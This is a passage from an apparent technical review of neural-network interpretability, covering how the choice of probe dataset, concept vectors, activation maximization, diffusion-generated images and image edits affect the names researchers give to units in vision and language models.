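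Rare concepts cause a similar problem. If Pascal has hardly any pool tables, a unit that detects both pool tables and horses will have its top 0.5% of activations filled with horses, and its score for pool tables will be close to zero even though it detects them. A better test would mix equal numbers of pool table and horse pictures and use one activation threshold for both. High activation on both would mean that the unit responds to both, but it might be responding to something they share, in which case neither name is right.

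The main result holds whether unit 239 has one meaning or two. If it has two, the name from each dataset is incomplete, and if it has one, at least one of the names is wrong. A researcher using only one probe dataset would have seen no sign of either problem.

### What differed between the two datasets

ADE20K and Pascal differ in which objects they show and how often. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images, which may be why the explanation of a cornfield included a dog. They also show the same scenes differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K shows the whole room.

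Rare concepts also make the scores less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat naming a unit as a kind of learning in reverse. Ordinary training searches for a network that matches a given label, and naming a unit searches for a label that matches a given part of a network. The probe dataset plays the role of the training set, so the usual statistics of small samples apply. For a concept that appears in a share ρ of n probe images, they show that with probability 1 − δ the measured AUC is within

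√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of its true value. For dogs, with δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.04 on Pascal and 0.14 on ADE20K. ADE20K has almost twice as many images, but so few of them contain dogs that its margin is more than three times as wide.

To find out how much a unit's name depends on chance, Yan and colleagues resample the probe images many times and record which concept scores highest each time. This gives the unit a set of plausible names instead of one. The method accounts only for sampling error. Their theory assumes that the probe images are random draws from the distribution of interest, and resampling Places photographs only produces more sets of Places photographs, so the invented unit would be named "lighthouse" every time.

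Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how well each dataset represents what the network learned from Places365. They reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's answers. The new layer matched 75.7% of the answers with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these numbers as upper limits on what any explanation learned from the dataset could account for. The figure was 89.3% in a similar test on a bird classifier, where the probe and training images came from the same collection. Some of the gap between ADE20K and Pascal may be due to size, because Pascal has about half as many images for relearning the 365 classes.

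### Whether to match the probe to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. *CLIP-Dissect* provides the most direct evidence for this advice, because its method can use different images with the same list of names. The probe images need no labels, because CLIP scores how well each one fits each name on the list. The method then records a unit's average activation for each image and gives the unit the name whose scores best follow those activations.

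Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit is the logit of a class and the right name is therefore known. The list always contained the 1,000 class names, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. They tried several rules for comparing scores with activations, including these three:

| Matching rule | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation and Broden |
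|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

SoftWPMI, the best rule, relies on the 100 images that activate the unit most and favours names that fit those images better than they fit the top images of other units. With this rule, replacing CIFAR-100 with ImageNet pictures more than doubled the share of correct names. Every rule did best when the set included ImageNet pictures, and adding unfamiliar pictures from Broden made little difference to the two better rules. The choice of rule mattered even more than the choice of pictures, so two studies that use the same probe dataset can still disagree about a unit.

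The method can sometimes name what a unit detects even when the image set has no pictures of it. CIFAR-100 has no dogs or birds, yet the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A unit's responses to unfamiliar pictures evidently carry some information about what it detects, and CLIP, unlike IoU, can pick up resemblances that a list of labelled objects would miss.

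Output units are trained to match a name, but units in the middle of a network have no known right answer. When people checked 500 random units, they judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match for 65.5%. Network Dissection often misnames even output units. On a Places365 ResNet18 read with Broden, it found the right name for 43.8% of the classes whose names Broden contains, compared with 58.1% for CLIP-Dissect. Some of the disagreement between ADE20K and Pascal may therefore be ordinary error in the method.

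When the images used to read a network differ too much from its training images, nonsensical explanations can score well. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used ADE20K to read a network trained to tell bird species apart. The best-scoring names for its highest activations included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22), neither of which appears in the bird photographs used in training. In a study with 100 participants, people rated the relevance of the ADE20K explanations at 1.51 out of 5. They rated explanations based on bird photographs, with outlines drawn by a segmentation model, at 4.30.

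But a probe dataset that matches the training data can lead to a worse name for a unit, as Places does for the lighthouse unit if the network was trained on Places. Lighthouses in Places photographs nearly always stand by the sea, so a researcher using them can't tell whether the unit responds to the lighthouse or the sea. ImageNet photographs make it possible to separate the two. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to know how a network will treat pictures from a new camera or another country has to use such pictures, however poorly they match the training data.

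Matched probe pictures are the safer basis for naming a unit, because they show what activates it in the network's normal use. Unmatched pictures show whether the name still holds when the usual surroundings change. If a unit in a bird classifier is named "pool table", the name may be a fair record of which ADE20K pictures activate the unit, but it is not evidence of what the unit learned.

### When a concept vector follows the surroundings

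Two concept vectors could both recognize a concept but point in different directions if each relied on whatever surrounds the concept in its own dataset. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much concept vectors depend on these surroundings. They trained vectors for 148 kinds of object from Broden on a ResNet50 that had been trained on ImageNet, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it for each vector. On new pictures, half of which contained the object, the vectors classified 81% correctly on average.

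The team then trained a second set of vectors on images that did not contain the object. For horses, they collected 50 pictures without a horse that the first classifier had mistaken for horse pictures, and labelled these as "horse". The second classifier recognized real horses almost as well as the first. Across the 148 concepts, accuracy was 74%, and the average similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

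Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original vectors rely heavily on things that accompany the object. The false-alarm test alone doesn't quite prove this. A false alarm for "horse" could be an empty pasture, but it could also be a cow, which is shaped much like a horse. Because the first classifier picked the pictures, the second was also bound to resemble it to some extent.

In a more direct test, the team kept the object in each test picture and replaced the background with a random one that didn't contain the concept. The standard vectors' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, only a little better than guessing. Part of the drop must come from the editing, since pasted objects look odd and many of these objects were small. To limit the role of the background, the team also trained vectors to predict where in the picture the object was. These were less accurate on ordinary pictures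 (63.3%) but fell only to 59.0% on the edited ones. Both kinds of vector were tested on the same edited pictures, so the pasting cannot have destroyed all the information about the objects, and the standard vectors must have depended more on the backgrounds.

Maps of which parts of a picture contributed to the answer suggest what the vectors used instead. They often highlighted the road and wheels for cars, and the upper corners of the picture for buildings, perhaps because sky there is a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. This clue depends on how photographers frame buildings, so it could fail on a dataset of close-ups.

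High accuracy on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept in its name. This could also help explain the result of Ramaswamy and colleagues. If the ADE20K vector for "sofa" partly responds to living rooms and the Pascal vector partly responds to people sitting down, both classifiers can do well while their vectors have almost nothing in common. Nobody has yet shown that this happened, but swapping the backgrounds in both datasets would be a fair test.

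### The same problem in language models

Researchers have met the same kind of surprise in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a unit and looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated it most. When they used questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. When they used Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. When they used novels, the top sentences were about characters taking things out of pockets, coats or briefcases.

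The team repeated this for 25 random units, using four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two people judged each group of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or was random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the groups from the top of a ranking and in 14% of the random groups. The patterns changed with the collection, and a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

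Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the most extreme sentences in one have little in common with those in another. A linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy, much as Torralba and Efros's classifier did with photographs. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences are often neighbours that would resemble one another anyway. Third, people see patterns too readily, and some annotators found far more than others.

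The result most damaging to the method came from a control experiment in which the team replaced the units with random directions in the same space. Both judges still found a pattern 82% of the time, so a clear pattern among the top examples is no evidence that a unit has a special role. The same control would be worth running on any image network whose units are named from a few top photographs.

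BERT does have some directions whose meaning is stable across collections, but they are much rarer than they appear to be in any one collection. The team divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, against about 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is small but far more than expected by chance.

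Researchers now often study the components of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of small network that Choi and Lim used to audit ImageNet, instead of units, but the results still depend on the data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests how well such components in Gemma 2, a language model from Google, detect whether a question can be answered, and finds that their performance carries over inconsistently from one dataset to another. The results also depend on the images or texts used to train the autoencoder, a dependence that *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* lists among the main criticisms of the method.

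Two autoencoders can also differ because their training started from different random points. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders trained on the same data from the language model Llama 3 8B, with only the random starting point changed. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 components shared only 30% of them. A researcher who found the same overlap between an autoencoder trained on Places and one trained on ImageNet would have learned nothing about the datasets. More data should help, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that components become more reproducible as the amount of data grows, even after overall performance has levelled off.

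### Checks that separate the causes

Swapping ADE20K for Pascal changes the photographs, the concepts' names and how often each concept appears at once. A researcher has to vary one of these and hold the others fixed to find out which one changed a unit's name.

*Matched crops* change the framing and keep the labels. In the lighthouse example, a researcher could crop the Places photographs until the tower fills 60% of the frame and the sea 10%, as in ImageNet. The unit's activation on these photographs would fall from 1.6 to 0.9, and its top class on Places would change to "coast". The top classes on the two datasets would then match, so framing must have caused the difference. If the top class had stayed the same after cropping, the researcher would have to look for another cause. Enlarging a small part of a photograph also blurs it, so the researcher should blur the uncropped comparison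 pictures to the same degree.

In the *exchanged labels* test, only the labels on the photographs change. The activations stay the same, so any new top class must come from the labels. For example, if someone labeled each Places photograph by whether it contained a seashore, both the lighthouses and the coasts might qualify, and the unit would become a "seashore" unit.

La Rosa and Gilpin ran a test of this kind on a Places365 ResNet18, keeping the ADE20K photographs but replacing the hand-drawn outlines with ones from a segmentation model. Although the network and photographs were unchanged, only 56% of the concepts in the explanations for the units' highest activations stayed the same. Some changes were trivial, such as "CD player" becoming "video player", and others came from the segmentation model's mistakes. Adding missing concepts can also improve an explanation. One unit seemed to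 respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for them, so the original explanation used the nearest available term, "trade name". When the team added "shop window" and similar concepts to the list, the explanation included them and its score rose.

A second image set is most useful if it separates things that usually occur together. For the lighthouse unit, that means pictures of lighthouses far from the sea. The activation is 0.1 when a tower fills 10% of the picture and there is no water, compared with 1.5 for a coast without a tower, so the unit responds much more to the coast than to the tower. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such pictures. For each image that strongly activates a unit, the method finds the most similar image, as measured by a model such as CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. It then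 looks for what the first image has and the second lacks. In the paper's example, a unit that responds to cartons might be named "cat" because cats like to sit in them. Pictures of cats without cartons rule that name out. The method works only if the collection contains the right pictures, so LINE and some other methods generate them instead.

If a unit keeps its name through all these changes to the pictures and labels, the remaining check is to retrain the network from several random starts and repeat the test with the same probe dataset. Output units are simple to compare because the "church" logit represents the same class in every copy. Other units can end up in different positions, so the researcher has to pair them by how similarly they respond to a common set of images. These images should be different from those used to name the units, because otherwise the pairing itself could make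 the names agree.

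## Generating and editing images to find what a class means to a network

When no collection contains the pictures needed to settle a unit's name, researchers can make them. Activation maximization means searching for an image that makes a unit or a logit as high as possible. For a unit with activation a(x), the search looks for

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ],

where R(x) is an optional penalty on images that look unnatural. The search uses no labelled photographs, so the class list of a probe dataset can't limit the answer. But something has to keep the images looking natural, and whatever does so can also influence what they show.

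### Searching pixel by pixel

The simplest search starts from random noise. The program calculates how a small change in the colour of each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without a penalty, this usually produces an image that activates the unit strongly but is unrecognizable. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) got recognizable pictures in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

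For the class "dumbbell", the generated pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The generated pictures support only the weaker claim that arms were more common in training pictures of dumbbells than in those of other classes. That is enough for an arm to raise the dumbbell score, even if many training pictures show a dumbbell lying on the floor. To find out how common the arms were, someone would have to count them in the training pictures.

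Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this kind of search separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. The two often appear together in photographs, but nothing pushes the search to draw something that doesn't raise the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether the generated pictures help people identify these causes. Participants judged which of two square patches, each covering part of an image, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 68% of the time after seeing generated pictures, 66% to 67% after seeing samples from a dataset, and 60% with no pictures. The search may still find causes, but people identified them about as well from dataset samples as from generated pictures.

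### Leaving the drawing to a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, added a second network, a generator trained on ImageNet to draw a realistic picture from a list of numbers. If y is the list and G(y) the picture, the search becomes

y* = argmax [ a(G(y)) − λ|y| ],

with a small weight λ on the penalty. The search now changes only y, so it can only find pictures that the generator is able to draw.

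One of the images generated for the "lawn mower" unit contained grass. Nguyen and colleagues consider this better evidence of what the unit responds to than a photograph of a mower on a lawn, which would not show whether the grass mattered. However, a generator trained on ImageNet might put grass under every lawn mower, whether or not the grass raised the unit's score.

To see how much the generator contributed, the team trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them the ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. The images in the copies were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the search often drew coherent objects for the ordinary classes but cut-up, oddly coloured or blurry ones for the altered classes. The network under study therefore strongly influenced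 the pictures. These alterations were drastic, though, so the test doesn't settle whether a subtler habit, such as drawing grass under lawn mowers, comes from the generator.

Another of their experiments links the generated images to the training data. The search produced good images of table lamps but no standard view of a school bus. Standard views make up 31% of ImageNet's table lamp photographs and only 2% of its school bus photographs. The team moved the standard views of school buses and four other things into new classes, then trained a network with these classes added. For the new school bus class, the search produced entire buses with wheels and windows. The generator had not changed, so the difference must have come from the new classes and their photographs. This is direct evidence that a dataset's capture bias can affect what a class means to a network.

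The generator also produced recognizable scenes for an AlexNet trained on Places, even though the generator itself was trained on ImageNet. For units inside that AlexNet, the images mostly matched the labels people had given them in the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues. The images sometimes added information, such as showing that a unit that responded to television screens also responded to people on television.

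### When the object disappears from the picture

Newer methods search for a text prompt. A diffusion model draws a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a prompt that a text encoder has converted into numbers. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, adjust those numbers until the pictures get a high probability for a chosen class. If G(z, t) is the picture drawn from noise z and prompt t, the search minimizes the average over z of

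−log p(c | G(z, t)).

It draws new noise at every step, so the prompt has to work for many pictures and not just one.

For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the prompt moved towards "flower", and the pictures showed flowers without bees. When Pennisi and colleagues restricted the prompt to real words and switched to another ImageNet network, the prompt became "a picture of flower cluster". The pictures for "dog sled" had dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and those for "flagpole" had the American flag. An older generator by Nguyen and colleagues still produced a bee for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues argue that it could only produce pictures like those in ImageNet, and so might hide what the classifier was using.

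A picture of flowers that scores high for "bee" shows that flowers can be enough for this network. A bee on a bare wall might score just as high, so the result doesn't show that bees themselves don't affect the score. It also doesn't show how many of the training pictures of bees include flowers. Negative-set bias may be part of the explanation. ImageNet-1K has very few flower classes, so most flowers have no correct label, and "bee" may win because the other classes fit even less well. The result of a search can also depend on its random starting point. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that some searches get stuck and produce unclear pictures, so a drift towards flowers is stronger evidence if it recurs from several starting points.

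*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) builds the whole prompt from real words, so that a person can read it. BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ...", and the search changes the words it fills in by adjusting numbers placed before the sentence. The team also compared these prompts with plain class names on 30 ImageNet classes. People had judged that a classifier recognized half of these classes mainly by features of the object, and the other half mainly by incidental features such as the background. The team generated 100 pictures per class and counted how many activated the class.

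| Prompt | Classes recognized by the object | Classes recognized by incidental features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| DEXTER's words | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For the first group, the class name worked about as well as the optimized words. For the second, fewer than half of the pictures generated from the class name activated the class, perhaps because they showed the object without the surroundings the classifier relied on. The optimized words raised the number by 20, but results varied so much between classes that the size of this gain is uncertain.

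### Proposing a label and testing it

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradual adjustment of a prompt with a series of guesses. The method needs access only to the activations of the unit under study, not to the network's weights. It starts with a scoreboard of ten labels. To choose them, it runs 50 photographs from each ImageNet-1K class through the network and takes the five classes with the highest average activation, plus five at random. It then scores these labels on generated pictures so that their scores are comparable with those of later labels.

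In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the labels and their scores and proposes a new label of one to three words. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL then makes five "realistic" photographs of it from different angles and in different lighting. The program runs the five pictures through the network and scores the label by the unit's average activation. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more label that summarizes the top three, and the program selects the label with the highest score.

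Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for a unit in a ResNet50 trained on Places365. These are some of the labels it tried:

| Round | Label | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

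The language model first suggested that a pool table and gym equipment had flat surfaces in common. When "flat surface" scored badly, it suggested the use of weights instead, and "weightlifting" scored far above everything else. A researcher who stopped at the starting labels would have named the unit "pool table", the name seven units got from ADE20K in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

"Weightlifting" may still not be the best name. It scored twice as high as "dumbbell", but a picture of weightlifting probably includes a person and a gym as well as weights. In a network trained to recognize places, the gym could matter most. Pictures of an empty gym and of someone lifting weights on a beach would help show whether the unit responds more to the gym or to the person and weights. But after round 3 the language model kept producing variations on weights and bars, including two labels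 already on the scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck on one idea and miss other things that a unit responds to.

The měasure of label quality was the AUC, here the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does. Over 100 units, the labels averaged 0.97 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 0.94 for one trained on Places365, while CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.87 and 0.89 respectively. Averaged over all the networks tested, the winning label came from the language model for a quarter of the units and from ImageNet's class names for the rest.

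The search starts from ImageNet's class names even when the network was trained on Places365, which may explain some odd results. It labeled one unit in the Places365 ResNet50 "miniskirt", with an AUC of 0.88 and "washbasin" a close second. CLIP-Dissect, which chose from 20,000 common English words, labeled the same unit "bathroom", with an AUC of 0.97. ImageNet-1K has a class for miniskirts but none for bathrooms. The language model could have proposed "bathroom", but its summary label was about clothing. Starting from scene names would be a fairer test for networks trained on scenes.

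The starting labels can also fail for a network trained on ImageNet. One of the features that contributed most to "bathing cap" in such a network received the label "graduation attire", and the pictures drawn for this label activated the feature only weakly. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to starting labels unrelated to the feature, and add that the feature is hard to describe.

### A generator has its own typical pictures

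Prompt-based methods test a word using pictures that a generator produces from it. If these differ from the pictures the network was trained on, a good label can get a low score. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, measured this mismatch for all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,200 training pictures and 50 test pictures per class, with the WordNet names as prompts. They then rewrote the prompts for 105 classes with ambiguous names, such as "drake", which had produced pictures of the musician instead of a duck.

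| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | Generated from class names | 68.5% |
| ImageNet | Generated from clearer prompts | 72.2% |
| Generated from class names | ImageNet | 23.0% |
| Generated from clearer prompts | ImageNet | 26.3% |
| Generated from clearer prompts | Generated from clearer prompts | 98.8% |

Clearer prompts recovered less than a third of the loss for the classifier trained on ImageNet. Some of the remaining mismatch comes from ImageNet's pictures. Those for "whiskey jug" show only clay jars with distinctive labels, while the generator also draws other kinds of whiskey jug. LINE might therefore give a low "whiskey jug" score to a unit that responds to ImageNet's clay jars, even though ImageNet calls them whiskey jugs.

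The much larger loss in the other direction suggests that the generated pictures of a class were too much alike. Marwood and colleagues support this by measuring how widely the pictures of a class spread out in CLIP's feature space. ImageNet's spread was more than twice that of the generated set with clearer prompts. Making the generator follow its prompts less strictly produced more varied pictures, and training on them raised accuracy on ImageNet from 26.3% to 43.4%. Adding random descriptions of size, position and style to the prompts raised it to 45.3%. The classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on the more varied pictures, with its accuracy falling to 59.2% after the first change and 50.9% after the second.

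When generated pictures are used to name units, a high score is more informative than a low one. If generated pictures of elevators strongly activate a unit, something in those pictures must be responsible. If they don't, the generator may have drawn only closed doors while the unit responds to the inside of the cabin. With five pictures per label, as in LINE, this can easily happen.

Even a high score can mislead if the generator adds things that the prompt doesn't mention. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, studied such associations by using Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a photograph, predicts the noise under each candidate caption, and picks the caption with the smallest error. On pictures of two fruits or vegetables in their natural colours, Stable Diffusion 2 matched the named one with the right colour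 21% of the time and with the other one's colour 64%. Fathi and colleagues explain that a word like "carrot" already implies orange, so the model applies the colour in the caption to the other object. When the objects had unnatural colours, the right answers rose to 62%, so the errors came largely from the objects' usual colours. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed the same tendency more strongly.

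The diffusion classifier depended more on backgrounds than OpenCLIP did. On 20 ImageNet classes, its accuracy fell from 91% to 77% when the background had a conflicting colour and to 72% when it had a conflicting texture, while OpenCLIP stayed at 90% or above. Fathi and colleagues suggest that image generation has similar weaknesses, but their only example is a scene in which a prompt for a square table made a round clock squarer. If they are right, the prompt "steam train" may also add tracks and smoke to the image, and the unit's score for the label would include its response to the tracks and smoke.

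Zaigrajew and colleagues tested how much LINE depends on its image generator by replacing Stable Diffusion XL with FLUX. On 100 units of the Places365 ResNet50, the highest scores were about the same. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 for the ImageNet ResNet50 and from 0.94 to 0.93 for the Places365 one. The test images still came from Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE had gained a little from using the same generator as the test. It kept the rest of its lead over the other methods with FLUX, but two generators trained on similar web images could share the same biases.

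LINE's labels do less well when tested on real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues had another model rate how well each photograph in a validation set fits a unit's label, then correlated these ratings with the unit's activations. The average correlation for LINE was 0.081 on the ImageNet ResNet50 and 0.036 on the Places365 one, where a rival method reached 0.057. Low values are partly unavoidable, because most photographs contain nothing related to a given label. Still, an AUC of 0.94 evidently doesn't mean that a label predicts a unit's response to ordinary photographs of places.

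### Removing things from real photographs

Editing a real photograph avoids some of these problems, because most of the picture stays as the camera recorded it. If x is the photograph and x′ the same photograph without some object, the effect of the object on a unit is

a(x) − a(x′).

Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit in the Places365 ResNet50 and used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the concept LINE had assigned to that unit. Removing a volcano brought the activation of the "volcano" unit close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" unit. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit.

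A person often needs to check the results. In some pictures the editing model left the object in place, and in others it changed things it should have left alone. For one unit, the activation rose after one of six removals. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the originals, which may lower the activation regardless of what was removed. A simple control would be to have the same model remove something irrelevant of about the same size. If removing a nearby hill left the "volcano" unit's activation high but removing the volcano lowered it, the editing process alone could not explain the drop.

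Edits can separate the effects of the tower and the sea on the invented lighthouse unit from the previous section, even though the two always appear together in its Places photographs of lighthouses. Replacing the tower with sky lowers the unit's activation from 1.6 to 1.5, while replacing the sea with grass lowers it to 0.1. The result also depends on what fills the gap. If the editing model filled the tower's place with more sea, which adds three times as much activation as the tower over the same area, the activation would rise to 1.8, and the tower would seem to suppress the unit.

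Removing an object from a photograph can show that the unit's response to that photograph depended on the object, while a generated picture, such as the flowers for "bee", shows that something else can be enough to produce a response without it. Testing what "bee" means to a network takes both kinds of evidence, measured on the class logit. A researcher could remove the bees from photographs of bees on flowers, and separately remove only the flowers from the same photographs. If the logit stayed high without the bees but fell without the flowers, the network would be recognizing flowers in those photographs. To show that the training pictures caused this, the researcher would have to change how often bees appear with flowers and retrain the network, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with the school buses.
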